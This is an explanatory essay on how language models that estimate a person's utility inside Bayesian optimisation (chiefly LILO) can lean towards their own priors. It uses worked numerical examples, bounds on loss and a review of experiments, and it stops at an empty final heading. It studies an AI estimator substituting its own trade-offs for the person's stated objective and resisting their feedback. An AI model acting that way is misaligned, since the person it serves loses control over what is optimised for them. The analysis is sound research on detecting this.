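# Bias towards their own priors in language models that estimate a person's utility

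## What does a language model do when it estimates a person's utility?

To estimate what a person wants, a language model reads their description of their goals and then scores or compares options on their behalf. An optimiser (a program that searches for good options) looks for the options with the highest estimates. Researchers use this method when trying each option takes a lot of time or money and people can describe a good result more easily than they can write a formula for one. Examples include choosing the climate settings of an office and the thicknesses of the parts in a car's frame. The estimates depend on both the person's description and what the model learned in training, and a score doesn't show how much each contributed.

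Suppose an engineer needs an image classifier for a phone. She writes two sentences saying that it must be small and fast enough to run on the phone, and that accuracy matters once it meets those requirements. She has 15,625 candidate designs, and must train each one she tries to measure its training time, accuracy, size and latency (the delay before the classifier returns an answer). A language model must then rank the trained designs for her. Her two sentences are enough to rank one design above another if it is smaller, faster and more accurate. But they don't determine which is better when one is three points more accurate and a fifth slower, and the model must still rank them.

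The engineer is the decision maker, the person whose preferences the search should serve. The four numbers are the outcome of trying a design, and her utility function is the rule by which she values outcomes. She has never written this rule down and probably could not. Researchers who test these methods have to write one down so that they can check the estimates against it. In *LILO*, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2026) use a test problem much like hers, with the same number of designs, and invent two people to go with it. One deploys classifiers on small devices and gives latency a weight of 0.40, size 0.30, accuracy 0.22 and training time 0.08, with steep penalties for designs that are too big or too slow. The other is a researcher who gives accuracy a weight of 0.60. The same four numbers can therefore describe a good design for one person and a poor one for the other, and only the person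 concerned can tell whether a design is good for them.

A language model that turns the decision maker's words into scores or comparisons of outcomes is a utility estimator. It also has a prior, which is how it would judge those outcomes before it reads anything from the engineer. Much of the writing about image classifiers ranks them by accuracy, so a model trained on that writing might well favor accuracy until she tells it otherwise, and perhaps afterwards too.

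### Searching when every trial is expensive

The engineer cannot train 15,625 networks. Bayesian optimisation is a search method for cases like hers. It picks each trial using a statistical model of the objective, usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every option, tried or not. Each result reduces the uncertainty about the design she tried and, to a lesser degree, about similar designs. Each of her designs consists of six choices of operation, and two designs are similar when they share most of the six.

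The assumption that similar designs have similar value is a prior in the statistical sense, and *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) explains how observations update it. The language model has a separate prior about what people want.

An acquisition rule then turns predictions into a decision about what to try next. A simple rule would pick the design most likely to beat the best one so far. The trouble, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* points out, is that such a rule ignores how large the improvement might be. Expected improvement takes the size into account, and Frazier, in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), describes it as the most common choice:

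EI(x) = E[ max(0, u(x) − u\*) ]

Here x is a design, u(x) its unknown value, u\* the best value found so far, and E the average over all the values that the Gaussian process allows for u(x). Suppose u\* is 0.70. One design has a predicted value of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its expected improvement is about 0.008. Another has a lower predicted value, 0.60, but a standard deviation of 0.20, so its expected improvement is about 0.040 and the rule selects it. The rule selects designs whose estimates are high or still uncertain, and over many rounds the trials concentrate on the designs that the estimates favour. An error in the estimates therefore affects which designs the engineer ever sees, as well as how they are ranked.

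### One round of LILO

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation needs a number after each trial, the value of the thing to be maximised. The engineer has no such number. What she wants to maximise is

g(f(x))

where x is a design, f is the trial that turns the design into an outcome y = f(x), and g is her utility function, which turns the outcome into a value. Training a network reveals f(x). No instrument reads g.

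LILO (Language-in-the-Loop Optimization) uses a language model to fill that gap. Kobalczyk and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in October 2025 and published a revised version in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

1. Before any trial, the language model writes a few questions for the decision maker. Its prompt casts it as an expert at telling whether this person will be satisfied with a set of outcomes, and supplies the names of the outcomes and whatever the person has already written. The person answers in ordinary language.
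2. The optimiser tries a first batch of designs. It draws them at random, unless someone has supplied a written note of background knowledge, in which case the language model proposes them.
3. The language model receives a table of all outcomes so far, together with the conversation, and writes new questions. Some are general (does one outcome matter more than another?) and some name two outcomes from the table and ask which the person prefers, and why.
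4. The language model condenses all the answers into a summary of the person's goals.
5. Using the summary, the language model labels pairs of outcomes: for each pair, it picks the one that the decision maker would prefer.
6. LILO fits a Gaussian process to the labels.
7. The acquisition rule, a version of expected improvement that allows for noise, picks the next batch of designs, and the procedure returns to step 3.

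When the engineer writes that latency matters more than accuracy, she gives evidence about every pair of designs in the table, whereas picking one design over another gives evidence about only those two. In simulations, LILO had its largest advantage over rival methods where feedback was scarce.

That reach depends on the language model, which has to apply each sentence to outcomes the person never discussed. In the main experiments of the first version, the person answered two questions per round, and the model labelled up to 64 pairs. The batch size equalled the number of choices in a design, which for the engineer is six. After two rounds she would have 12 trained designs and 66 possible pairs. After eight rounds she would have 48 designs and 1,128 pairs, but would have answered fewer than twenty questions. Almost every label the Gaussian process receives is therefore about a pair she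 never judged.

In the ICML version, LILO chooses the first group of pairs at random. It fits a provisional Gaussian process to their labels and uses it to select designs for the next group, by a criterion that favours pairs whose better member is likely to have high utility. At every round, LILO also discards the old labels and has the language model produce new ones, so a late remark from the engineer can change how the language model judges early designs.

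### From labels to a utility function

A pairwise label is a bare judgement, y over y′, with no number attached. To get from labels to values, the Gaussian process needs an assumption about how labels arise. The standard one is the probit model:

P(y ≻ y′) = Φ( (g(y) − g(y′)) / (√2 σ) )

The left side is the probability that the label favours outcome y over outcome y′. On the right, g(y) and g(y′) are the utilities of the two outcomes, σ is the amount of noise in each judgement, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It is as if the labeller read each utility with a random error of standard deviation σ and then chose the outcome with the higher reading. The denominator is √2 σ because that is the standard deviation of the difference between the two readings. If the two utilities are equal, the label is equally likely to favour either outcome.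 If they differ by √2 σ, the label favours the better outcome 84 per cent of the time, and at twice that gap about 98 per cent.

Fitting searches for utilities that would have made the given labels likely, while keeping the utilities of similar designs close. LILO describes the result as exploration "with calibrated uncertainty". That description is fair for random labelling errors, because they contradict one another, so the uncertainty stays wide, and further labels average them out.

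The Gaussian process cannot detect a consistent bias in the labels. Suppose the language model picks the more accurate design in every close case, whatever the engineer wrote. The probit model cannot distinguish a labeller who is consistently right about her from one who is consistently wrong, so the Gaussian process would give accuracy a heavy weight and report little uncertainty about it. That uncertainty is about what the labels imply, assuming they reflect g, and more labels from the same language model cannot test that assumption.

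### What the labelling prompt contains

For numerical outcomes, the labelling prompt includes the summary of the person's answers and a table with one row for each of the two options. The prompt is more explicit in one of the experiments added in the ICML version, where the options are summaries of news articles and the optimiser tunes four settings of the model that writes them. Under this prompt, a second model must judge from the standpoint of the decision maker whom the feedback describes, and count any explicit praise or criticism of a candidate as a strong signal. It must also compare each pair independently, give a short reason, and choose exactly one winner.

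Two instructions in that prompt matter for bias. The first forbids ties, so the model has to pick a winner even when the person's feedback gives no basis for choosing, and that label looks the same as one based on the person's own words. The second directs the model to assess coverage, faithfulness, readability, conciseness and completeness, using the article and a reference summary. The simulated reader in that experiment did care about these qualities. A different reader might want a lively summary and not mind if it left something out, but the prompt would still list the same qualities.

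### Pairs, scores and weights

Instead of asking the language model to compare pairs of outcomes, one can ask it to score each outcome from 0 to 1 and fit an ordinary Gaussian process to the scores. Kobalczyk and colleagues built this variant too. It needs fewer judgements, one per outcome, and the scores show how much better one outcome is than another, which a single pairwise label cannot. But the model has to keep to one scale across dozens of outcomes, and the pairwise version gave more reliable estimates in their comparison. They note a similar pattern in people, such as radiologists, who judge image quality more consistently when they compare two scans than when they rate one.

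If a model scores every design 0.1 too high, comparing designs in pairs cancels the error. Pairwise comparison does not correct a wrong trade-off, however. A model that overvalues accuracy relative to latency will score accurate designs too high, and it will also choose them too often in pairs.

Some estimators return neither. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) works with a fixed list of items, such as flights or exam timetables, and a written statement of what the person wants. In LISTEN-U, one of its two algorithms, the language model reads the statement and proposes a weight for each numerical attribute. The program rescales the attributes to run from 0 to 1, computes the weighted sum for every item, and shows the model the top item with its original price, duration and so on. The model criticises the item and revises the weights, and the cycle repeats. The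 other algorithm, LISTEN-T, is a tournament in which the model picks a winner from each of several small random batches, then an overall winner from among them.

A person can inspect more of the estimate with LISTEN-U than with LISTEN-T. LISTEN-U produces a short list of weights, so the engineer could look at hers and object that 0.5 for accuracy is far too much. But a weighted sum cannot express "accuracy matters only once the design is small enough", which is what she wrote, and Jovine and colleagues find that LISTEN-U may do worse than other methods when a person's real rankings do not fit such a sum. LISTEN-T's tournament does not have this restriction, but it produces no weights to read. LILO is more like LISTEN-T in this respect, because its Gaussian process can take almost any shape and nobody can check it at a glance.

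*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) gives the language model a much smaller role. The task is to find which of many language models suits a user, and the main evidence is the user's own choices between pairs of them. The user may add a short cue, such as a wish for a cheap model. An auxiliary language model then reads the cue alongside published facts about each candidate and marks the candidate 1 if it fits the cue and 0 if it doesn't. A parameter sets how strongly these marks influence the search, and a cap on their influence limits the harm from a misread cue. In LILO, the language model supplies all the labels, and there is no comparable parameter.

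### Where world knowledge enters

The language model's general knowledge can enter LILO at four points. If that knowledge does not fit the person, what goes wrong depends heavily on where it entered.

The model's prior first affects the estimate through the questions the model asks. A model with background knowledge of latency can ask the engineer a sensible question about it, which is one reason to use a language model. But the choice of questions also limits what she talks about. If the model's prior is that nobody minds a long training time, it may never ask about it, and her view will go unrecorded unless she volunteers it.

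The model's priors can also enter, less visibly, through the summary of her answers. The prompt for this step requests a summary that is "as quantitative as possible", but people's answers often aren't quantitative. In one published conversation about the climate of an office, the decision maker, simulated by a second language model, first likes a floor temperature of around 22 to 24 degrees, later calls 20 to 22 degrees perfect, and later still prefers 20 to 24. The utility function behind these answers treats anything from 19 to 26 degrees as fully comfortable. A summary that must contain numbers has to settle on some range, and a model that has read building standards can supply a typical one. The labelling step then treats that range as the person's own.

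The model's priors enter the estimate most directly through the labels. There are many labels, most concern pairs that the engineer never discussed, and the model must fill in every trade-off she left open. Much of this is welcome, since she does not want to explain that a shorter delay is better than a longer one. Whether a particular assumption helps her or replaces her objective with another depends on what she said and what she would say if asked.

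When someone supplies a note of background knowledge, the language model also writes the first batch of designs, which LILO would otherwise draw at random. The note may name a promising design or range, or it may only explain what the variables mean, in which case the model has to work out from its training which designs are likely to be good. In *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024) had already used GPT-3.5 to suggest five starting points for tuning machine-learning models, without giving it any previous results. Its suggestions led to better searches than random starting points did, even without any description of the data. They were also less varied than random ones. The model tended to change several settings together, in patterns that differed between tasks, whereas random methods choose each setting separately.

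A skewed label is more dangerous than a narrow first batch. In the expression g(f(x)), a suggestion about where to start is mostly a guess about f, meaning which designs will turn out fast or accurate, and the trials test that guess. Liu and colleagues could measure the score of every setting they tried, so a poor start only wasted some trials. A label is a guess about g, which is how the engineer would trade off training time, accuracy, size and latency. Her trials measure those four outcomes but not how she weighs them, so they can't show that the model's guess is wrong. Only she can do that, and LILO collects her feedback twice a round.

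### The concern in the first version

Kobalczyk and colleagues raised this problem in the closing discussion of the October 2025 version of their paper. They wrote that estimators built on language models may occasionally encode preferences or priors "too strongly", risking "subtle bias toward the model's ..." and away from the person's intended target. They considered the effect manageable in their own experiments. For future work, they suggested calibration, which would correct the estimator's outputs to match a reference such as the person's own choices, or adaptive weighting, which would adjust the influence of the model's prior according to the evidence for it. Both were meant to preserve the benefit of the model's knowledge while keeping the estimate responsive to feedback. The discussion section of the ICML version no longer contains this passage, although the algorithm in that version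 still takes every label from the language model.

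## When does using world knowledge become replacing the person's objective?

A prior can be too strong only by some standard of how strong it ought to be. A smaller version of the engineer's problem supplies a standard that a reader can check by hand. Suppose her designs differ only in accuracy and speed, both on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. Her utility is a weighted sum, with 0.2 on accuracy and 0.8 on speed. Before it reads anything from her, the language model would use the opposite weights, 0.8 and 0.2. These weights are its default. She has trained two designs:

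| Design | Accuracy | Speed | Her utility | Utility under the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

She prefers B, while the default favours A. If the estimator mixes the two sets of weights, with a share w for the default and 1 − w for hers, it scores A at 0.50 + 0.30w and B at 0.66 − 0.12w. The two are equal when w = 0.16/0.42, or about 0.38. The estimator labels B the winner, as she would, when w is below that value, and A when w is above it. Nobody can read w directly from a language model, but it is a convenient measure of how far the model's labels lean towards the default.

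### Three kinds of prior

Some of a language model's prior knowledge is about how options lead to outcomes, for instance that a network with fewer operations usually runs faster. This is knowledge of f in the expression g(f(x)), and trials correct it. For example, training design B shows that its speed is 0.7, even if the language model predicted a different speed.

A model also brings knowledge of what people usually want. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked two language models what a flyer would prefer before showing them any of that flyer's choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers favoured cheaper, shorter and earlier flights, which plausibly matches most flyers. Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, mostly answered "no preference", apart from a moderate preference for fewer stops. Such a prior can be accurate about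 a population and still be wrong about one member of it. If most people who ask for an image classifier care mainly about accuracy, then 0.8 and 0.2 is a sensible first guess about the engineer.

Finally, training may give a model evaluative leanings of its own, such as a disposition to rate accurate classifiers above fast ones, that are not forecasts of what anyone wants. Whose preferences these leanings resemble is a separate, empirical question. A leaning and a forecast can produce the same label, A over B, but they should respond differently to facts about people. If we tell the model that the request comes from a team whose members nearly all care about speed, a forecast should shift towards speed, but a leaning need not, because it was never about the team. For the same reason, a leaning is not evidence of what the engineer wants, except where it happens to match what people like her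 want.

In practice, a model's forecast of what a person wants is hard to distinguish from a leaning of its own, and the forecast can become so fixed that it works like one. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes language models that fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A proper forecast would give that preference most of the probability and keep some for others. If the other preferences get no probability, feedback from a person who holds one of them can't correct the model's estimate.

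### How quickly a prior should fade

Bayes' rule says how a forecast about people should combine with evidence about one person:

P(θ | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | θ) × P(θ)

θ stands for the person's weights. P(θ) is the prior, the probability of those weights before any feedback. P(feedback | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with those weights would say or choose what this person did. The left side is the posterior, the probability of those weights given the feedback, and ∝ means the products still need rescaling to sum to 1.

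The rule needs a prior because feedback leaves much of what a person wants undetermined, and an estimator without one could not label most pairs. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is expensive. The customer may like JetBlue enough to pay more, but may still prefer cheaper flights when the airline is the same. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from a game in which one player knew a set of flight preferences and had to convey them to another in ordinary language. Even when some players tried to describe everything they wanted, the trade-offs between features stayed ambiguous.

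The prior matters less as the model sees more of the engineer's choices. Suppose there are only two kinds of engineer. Accuracy types give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and speed 0.2, speed types do the reverse, and the model's prior is that nine engineers in ten are accuracy types. This engineer judges several pairs with the same gaps as A and B, and picks the faster design each time. People are not perfectly consistent, so suppose her choices follow the probit model with √2 σ = 0.2. A speed type would then pick the faster design 79 per cent of the time and an accuracy type about 10 per cent, so each such choice multiplies the odds that she is a speed type by about eight.

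Because utility is linear in the weights, averaging over the two types gives the mixture described above, with w equal to the current probability that she is an accuracy type. That probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.53 after one choice, 0.12 after two and 0.02 after three. After one choice, the estimator still puts A above B, which is wrong for her. The estimate is still reasonable if nine in ten engineers really are accuracy types, because one choice could easily have been a slip. After the second choice, w is below 0.38 and the label changes to B.

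A plain statement can provide as much evidence as several choices. Suppose half of speed types would write "speed matters to me far more than accuracy", but only one in a hundred accuracy types would. That sentence alone lowers w from 0.90 to 0.15.

The prior enters the calculation once, while each new piece of relevant feedback multiplies the odds again, so the prior's influence has to shrink unless it gave the truth a probability of zero. Irrelevant feedback doesn't have this effect. The estimator would learn nothing from twenty remarks about the size of the network about how the engineer trades accuracy against speed, and it would be right to keep its default on that question however long the conversation had run.

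Substitution occurs when the prior keeps its influence after feedback that should have displaced it, or decides a question that the person has already answered. An estimator whose w is still 0.5 after ten choices of the faster design has replaced the engineer's objective. To identify substitution, we have to check whether the labels depend on the feedback as they should, not just whether they are correct. The estimator with one choice to go on can label pairs wrongly without substitution. For a researcher who cares mostly about accuracy, an estimator could ignore everything the researcher says and still label most pairs correctly.

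Language models do not reliably meet that standard. Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to 624 simulated users over five rounds. In each round a model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. An exact Bayesian calculation that started by treating every set of preferences as equally likely was right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Gemma 2 9B was right 37 per cent of the time after one round and after five, and thirty rounds did not help. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Gemma also did worse for users whose preferences were further from its prior, an effect that was much smaller for the Bayesian calculation.

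That looks like a prior that persists despite the evidence, but some of the failure has another cause. When the researchers gave Gemma the Bayesian calculation's estimate of the user's preferences in words, its recommendations hardly improved. A model that cannot apply a preference it is given will also fail to improve with feedback, whatever its prior. These are also older models, and language models have done better on other tasks. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta et al., 2025), models predicted a biased coin from examples of its flips. They often started with badly calibrated expectations, but with enough flips they updated in a broadly Bayesian way. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compares five families of models and reports that larger and more capable ones update more coherently. The coin task is simpler than estimating a person's preferences,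 though, because a coin's bias is a single number and every flip is direct evidence about it.

### When the words and the wish differ

Suppose instead that the engineer writes "only speed matters", and that a third design, C, scores 0.1 for accuracy and 0.75 for speed. Read literally, her sentence gives accuracy a weight of 0 and speed a weight of 1, so C wins with 0.75, against 0.70 for B and 0.40 for A. Under her actual weights, B is best at 0.66, followed by C at 0.62 and A at 0.50. She was thinking of usable classifiers when she wrote the sentence and didn't consider one like C, which is nearly always wrong.

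Here the literal reading is wrong, and the model can correct it using its knowledge of what people want from a classifier. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) argues more generally that an estimator should treat even an explicitly written objective as evidence about what the person wants. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and keeping to dirt paths. She didn't imagine that the robot might encounter lava, so her objective doesn't mention it, and a robot that follows the objective literally drives into the lava.

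Lin and colleagues treat a customer's words in a similar way. Their model infers which preferences would have made someone likely to phrase a request as they did. If a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" when "the expensive flight" would have identified the same one, the model treats that choice as evidence that the airline matters. This inference improved accuracy by 12 per cent in relative terms over models that used the words only to identify a flight. In Bayes' rule, this kind of world knowledge belongs to the likelihood because it concerns how people with given preferences talk, so its effect on the estimate depends on what the person said.

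But an estimator that is allowed to depart from the person's words could also substitute its own objective, since it could defend almost any label as what the person really meant. In this case, B ranks first for any weight on accuracy between about 0.11 and 0.43. Raising the weight from the literal 0 to the engineer's true 0.2 therefore changes the top choice from C, which is useless, to B. A weight of 0.5 would make A the top choice, but the uselessness of C doesn't justify going that far. Everyone knows that a classifier has to work, but that doesn't imply this engineer would give up so much speed for more accuracy when B already works.

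An estimator that departs from the person's literal words must also remain open to correction. The engineer might reply that she is testing the phone's hardware and doesn't care whether the classifier is right. Then C is the best design, and an estimator that keeps marking it down is no longer interpreting her. When the literal and charitable readings rank the leading designs differently, the easiest remedy is usually to show her B and C and ask which she prefers. LILO's question step allows this.

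### Why more labels do not help

A labeller can give wrong labels because it makes random errors or because it consistently applies the wrong weights. Suppose one labeller uses the engineer's own weights but is erratic, with √2 σ = 0.32, so it picks B over A 69 per cent of the time. Another is steadier, with √2 σ = 0.10, but uses w = 0.5. It scores A at 0.65 and B at 0.60, so it picks A 69 per cent of the time. A single label from either is weak evidence. With 25 independent labels from each, the erratic labeller's majority choice is right about 98 per cent of the time, while the biased labeller's is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

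*LILO* relies on the noise term in its Gaussian process to "absorb the comparison noise". That works for the erratic labeller. With the biased labeller, a larger σ makes each label count for less, so it takes more labels to reach the same conclusion that A is better. If a language model gives consistent labels, fitting will tend to make σ small, because consistent labels can be fitted with little noise.

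Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study the same difficulty for an optimiser that receives numerical scores. Written for the engineer, their equation for the score at trial t is

y_t = u(x_t) + m(x_t) + η_t

where u is her utility, η_t is random noise that changes from trial to trial, and m is a fixed, unknown error that never exceeds ε in size. Averaging removes η. It leaves u + m, and the scores contain nothing that would separate the two.

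The Gaussian process's uncertainty does not reflect this error. Once the settings of the process are fixed, the standard formula calculates the uncertainty at a design from which designs the optimiser has tried, not from the scores they received. The uncertainty therefore narrows around u + m just as it would around u, and the usual confidence intervals may no longer contain the true value. Bogunovic and Krause correct the intervals by widening them with a term that grows as the square root of the number of trials, which requires knowing ε. Their other algorithm achieves a similar guarantee without knowing ε. Neither algorithm eliminates the loss, and they prove that in general no algorithm can avoid an average loss per trial of the order of ε.

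### How much a biased estimate can cost

The damage does have a ceiling if the estimates are close to the truth everywhere. Write û(x) for the estimated utility of design x, and suppose that û(x) is within ε of u(x) for every design. Let x̂ be the design with the highest estimate and x\* the design that is truly best. Then

u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − ε ≥ û(x\*) − ε ≥ u(x\*) − 2ε

The first step holds because the estimate of x̂ is too high by at most ε. The next holds because x̂ has the highest estimate, so û(x̂) is at least û(x\*). The last holds because the estimate of x\* is too low by at most ε. The chosen design is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. The loss reaches 2ε only if the estimate of the chosen design is too high by ε and the estimate of the best one is too low by ε. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the order doesn't change and the chosen design is still the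 best one.

With w = 0.5, the estimator overrates A by 0.15 and underrates B by 0.06. So ε is 0.15, and the loss from choosing A can be at most 0.30. The actual loss is 0.16. For any design whose scores lie between 0 and 1, the utilities computed from the engineer's weights and from the default differ by at most 0.6, so ε is at most 0.6w and the loss at most 1.2w. With w = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.06 for any set of designs, which is some reason not to worry about a slight lean towards the default.

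Large errors can also be harmless. At w = 0.35 the estimator overrates A by more than 0.10 but still correctly ranks B above A, so it chooses B. Banerjee and Gopalan, in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, identify conditions under which standard algorithms keep improving towards the best choice even though their model of the rewards is badly wrong. This is consistent with Bogunovic and Krause's result, which describes what can happen in general, while Banerjee and Gopalan describe favourable cases. Whether a given decision maker is a favourable case depends on her utility function, which nobody has written down.

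The weak point of the 2ε bound is that it requires an error of at most ε on every design, so a small average error is not enough. If an estimator is nearly perfect on 15,624 designs and overrates the remaining one by 0.5, its average error is negligible, but the optimiser may well choose that one design.

### Errors where the search goes

Optimisation tends to find designs whose estimates are too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that whoever chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because an option can have the highest estimate partly because it is good and partly because random error raised its estimate. If three designs are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.085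 on average, and with thirty designs by 0.20. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, a finding that still holds after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulated figures. Random errors therefore affect the choice most when the options are nearly equal, and a wrong choice then loses little value.

Bias is more harmful because the default overrates a design in proportion to how far its accuracy exceeds its speed. A search guided by it therefore moves steadily towards accurate, slow designs, including ones the engineer would rate well below what she already has. Suppose the optimiser uses w = 0.5 and has found B, which it estimates at 0.60. It then finds A, estimates it at 0.65, and recommends it. The estimated utility has risen by 0.05, but the engineer's actual utility has dropped from 0.66 to 0.50. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement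 Learning* documents this pattern across a wide range of simulated environments, where optimising an imperfect proxy for the true objective beyond some point often lowers performance on the true objective.

Labels can be biased in this way and still have high average accuracy. In *LILO*, labels on three synthetic problems agreed with the simulated person's utility for 85 per cent of pairs in the first round and for more than 90 per cent later. The rise is good evidence that the labels respond to feedback. But most pairs are easy. Any sensible weights correctly rank a pair in which one design is both faster and more accurate, and half of all pairs with random scores are like this. When w is 0.4, the estimator is just biased enough to rank A and B in the wrong order. If the accuracy and speed of two designs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, this estimator still agrees with the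 engineer on 87 per cent of pairs.

The hardest pairs to rank are those between the best designs. Once a search has discarded the designs that are worse on every count, each remaining design is better than its rivals at one thing and worse at another, so the ranking depends entirely on how much weight the person gives each. Few pairs are of this kind. After eight rounds of LILO, the engineer would have 1,128 pairs, of which only 45 would compare two of her ten best designs. An estimator could get all 45 wrong and still rank 96 per cent of all the pairs correctly. LILO's rule for selecting pairs concentrates on likely winners. This is sensible if the labels are only noisy, because the extra labels average out the noise among the designs she is likely to choose from. If the labels are biased, the rule collects more biased labels on the pairs where the bias decides the ranking.

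Correcting one of the two kinds of error can make the other worse. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which typically moves each estimate towards a prior to correct for the luck in it. This helps when the estimates are noisy readings of the engineer's utility and the prior is a fair forecast. But if an estimator treats her few remarks as noisy and moves its estimates towards the language model's default, it raises w.

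## Did the bias appear in the experiments that first raised it?

In October 2025, the first version of *LILO* described the bias as "manageable" because the method had done well on various test problems and utility functions. This performance is some evidence that its language model followed what the simulated person said. But the experiments did not measure bias, and in several of them a model that relied heavily on its own prior about which outcomes are good would probably have done well too.

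### The test cases

Each test case combines an outcome function, f, with a utility function, g. The first version had eight test cases. The ICML version had ten, after adding Edge and Research, the two people choosing an image classifier.

| Outcome function | What the optimiser sets | What it observes | Utility functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 8 numbers | 4 numbers with no everyday meaning | L1 distance, beta products, piecewise linear |
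| Vehicle safety | Thickness of 5 parts at the front of a car | Mass and two measures of crash severity | Beta products, piecewise linear |
| Car cab design | Thickness of 7 parts of a car's body | Weight and the effects of a side impact | Piecewise linear |
| Thermal comfort | 8 conditions in a room | 4 measures of discomfort and the floor temperature | Office worker, athlete |
| Classifier design | 6 choices of operation | Training time, accuracy, size, latency | Edge, Research |

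DTLZ2 is a standard test function for optimisers. It calculates its outcomes from sines and cosines, and the language model receives them labelled only y_1 to y_4. In the two car problems, every outcome is a reduction in weight, force or damage, so a higher value is always better.

A piecewise linear utility gives each outcome a threshold and rewards improvement much more below the threshold than above it:

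h(y) = β₁y + (β₂ − β₁)t  if y < t

h(y) = β₂y  if y ≥ t

Here y is one outcome, t is its threshold, and β₁ and β₂ are the values of a unit of improvement below and above t. The utility is the sum of h over all outcomes. (The first version of the paper has β₁ − β₂ in the first line, which is presumably a mistake because it would make a design that just missed the threshold worth more than one that met it.) For the first outcome of DTLZ2, t is 1.0, β₁ is 4.0 and β₂ is 0.4. Before any rescaling, raising that outcome from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.40 to the utility, and raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 adds 0.04.

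Beta products convert each outcome to a value between 0 and 1 using the cumulative beta distribution, then multiply the values together, so a single outcome at zero makes the whole utility zero. For the reduction in a vehicle's mass, the conversion is √y, so an outcome of 0.25 becomes 0.50.

L1 distance adds up how far each outcome is from its target, so utility is highest when every outcome is at its target. For DTLZ2, the targets are 0.8, 1.0, 0.7 and 1.25. Overshooting a target lowers utility as much as falling short by the same amount, so a higher outcome is not always better.

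In the thermal comfort cases, each outcome gets a score from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully comfortable), and the utility is the geometric mean of the five scores. The office worker is fully comfortable with a draught risk of up to 10 per cent and finds 35 per cent unacceptable. The athlete is fully comfortable with up to 30 per cent and finds 45 per cent unacceptable, but is stricter about everything else. A floor at 25 degrees is fully comfortable for the office worker but unacceptable to the athlete, whose utility for the whole room is then zero.

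### How the runs worked

Each run had eight rounds, and the person answered twice in each round. The ICML version repeats each test case 32 times. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, played the person. Its prompt described the utility function and listed every outcome with its exact utility. The model had to answer in the first person without revealing the formula.

The researchers wrote the person's opening message. For L1 distance, the person names the target. For piecewise linear utilities, the person lists every threshold and explains that falling short matters more than exceeding it. For beta products, the person asks for every outcome to be as close to 1 as possible and warns that one low outcome does a lot of damage. Only the thermal comfort message leaves nearly everything unspecified, with the person just asking for conditions within "my thermal comfort preferences".

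Kobalczyk and colleagues compared LILO with four other methods. Each round, true utility BO receives the exact utility of two outcomes, and preferential BO receives error-free comparisons for two pairs of outcomes. The other two use the same conversation as LILO, but a language model proposes the new designs instead of an acquisition rule. In the two-step version, the model first estimates the utility of the designs tried so far, while in the direct version it proposes new ones directly from the conversation and the outcomes.

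### LILO's early lead

For DTLZ2, *LILO* gives the true utility of the best design tried so far, averaged over 30 runs. All the methods begin with a random batch, so they have the same score after round 1.

| Utility function | All, round 1 | LILO, rounds 2 and 8 | True utility BO, rounds 2 and 8 | Preferential BO, rounds 2 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0.28 | 0.42, 0.69 | 0.33, 0.54 | 0.31, 0.50 |
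| Beta products | 0.61 | 0.66, 0.76 | 0.63, 0.76 | 0.63, 0.74 |
| Piecewise linear | 0.65 | 0.77, 0.86 | 0.71, 0.86 | 0.68, 0.83 |

LILO was ahead in all three cases after the second round. By the eighth, true utility BO had caught up in two of them. LILO kept a large lead only with L1 distance, where the opening message gave LILO the target, while the other methods had to find it from two scores or comparisons a round. Some of LILO's advantage therefore probably comes from how much information the researchers put in that message.

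The results for the other test cases appear only as curves, which show a similar pattern, with LILO's advantage greatest in the early rounds. Even with one answer per round, LILO could outperform methods that received 8 to 16 exact scores or comparisons. The acquisition rule made some difference, and LILO roughly matched true utility BO with Thompson sampling, which picks designs by drawing one plausible utility function at random.

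LILO's lead disappeared when the researchers extended the runs to sixteen rounds. The methods with exact feedback caught up and in some cases overtook it. On a scale standardised within each test case, preferential BO rose from 0.844 after eight rounds to 0.939 after sixteen. Kobalczyk and colleagues expected this because language models have limited ability to learn from examples in a prompt. A consistent bias in the labels could produce the same pattern. The methods with exact feedback would keep approaching the best design, while LILO would settle on the design that is best by a slightly wrong standard. The curves do not distinguish between these explanations.

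In some cases where the outcomes had familiar meanings, the two methods in which a language model proposed the designs started with good designs but improved little over the remaining rounds. Language models' weakness at searching through numbers is a more likely cause than a prior that resists feedback, because the two-step version estimates utilities from language-model labels much as LILO does, and LILO kept improving.

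### Gains from background knowledge

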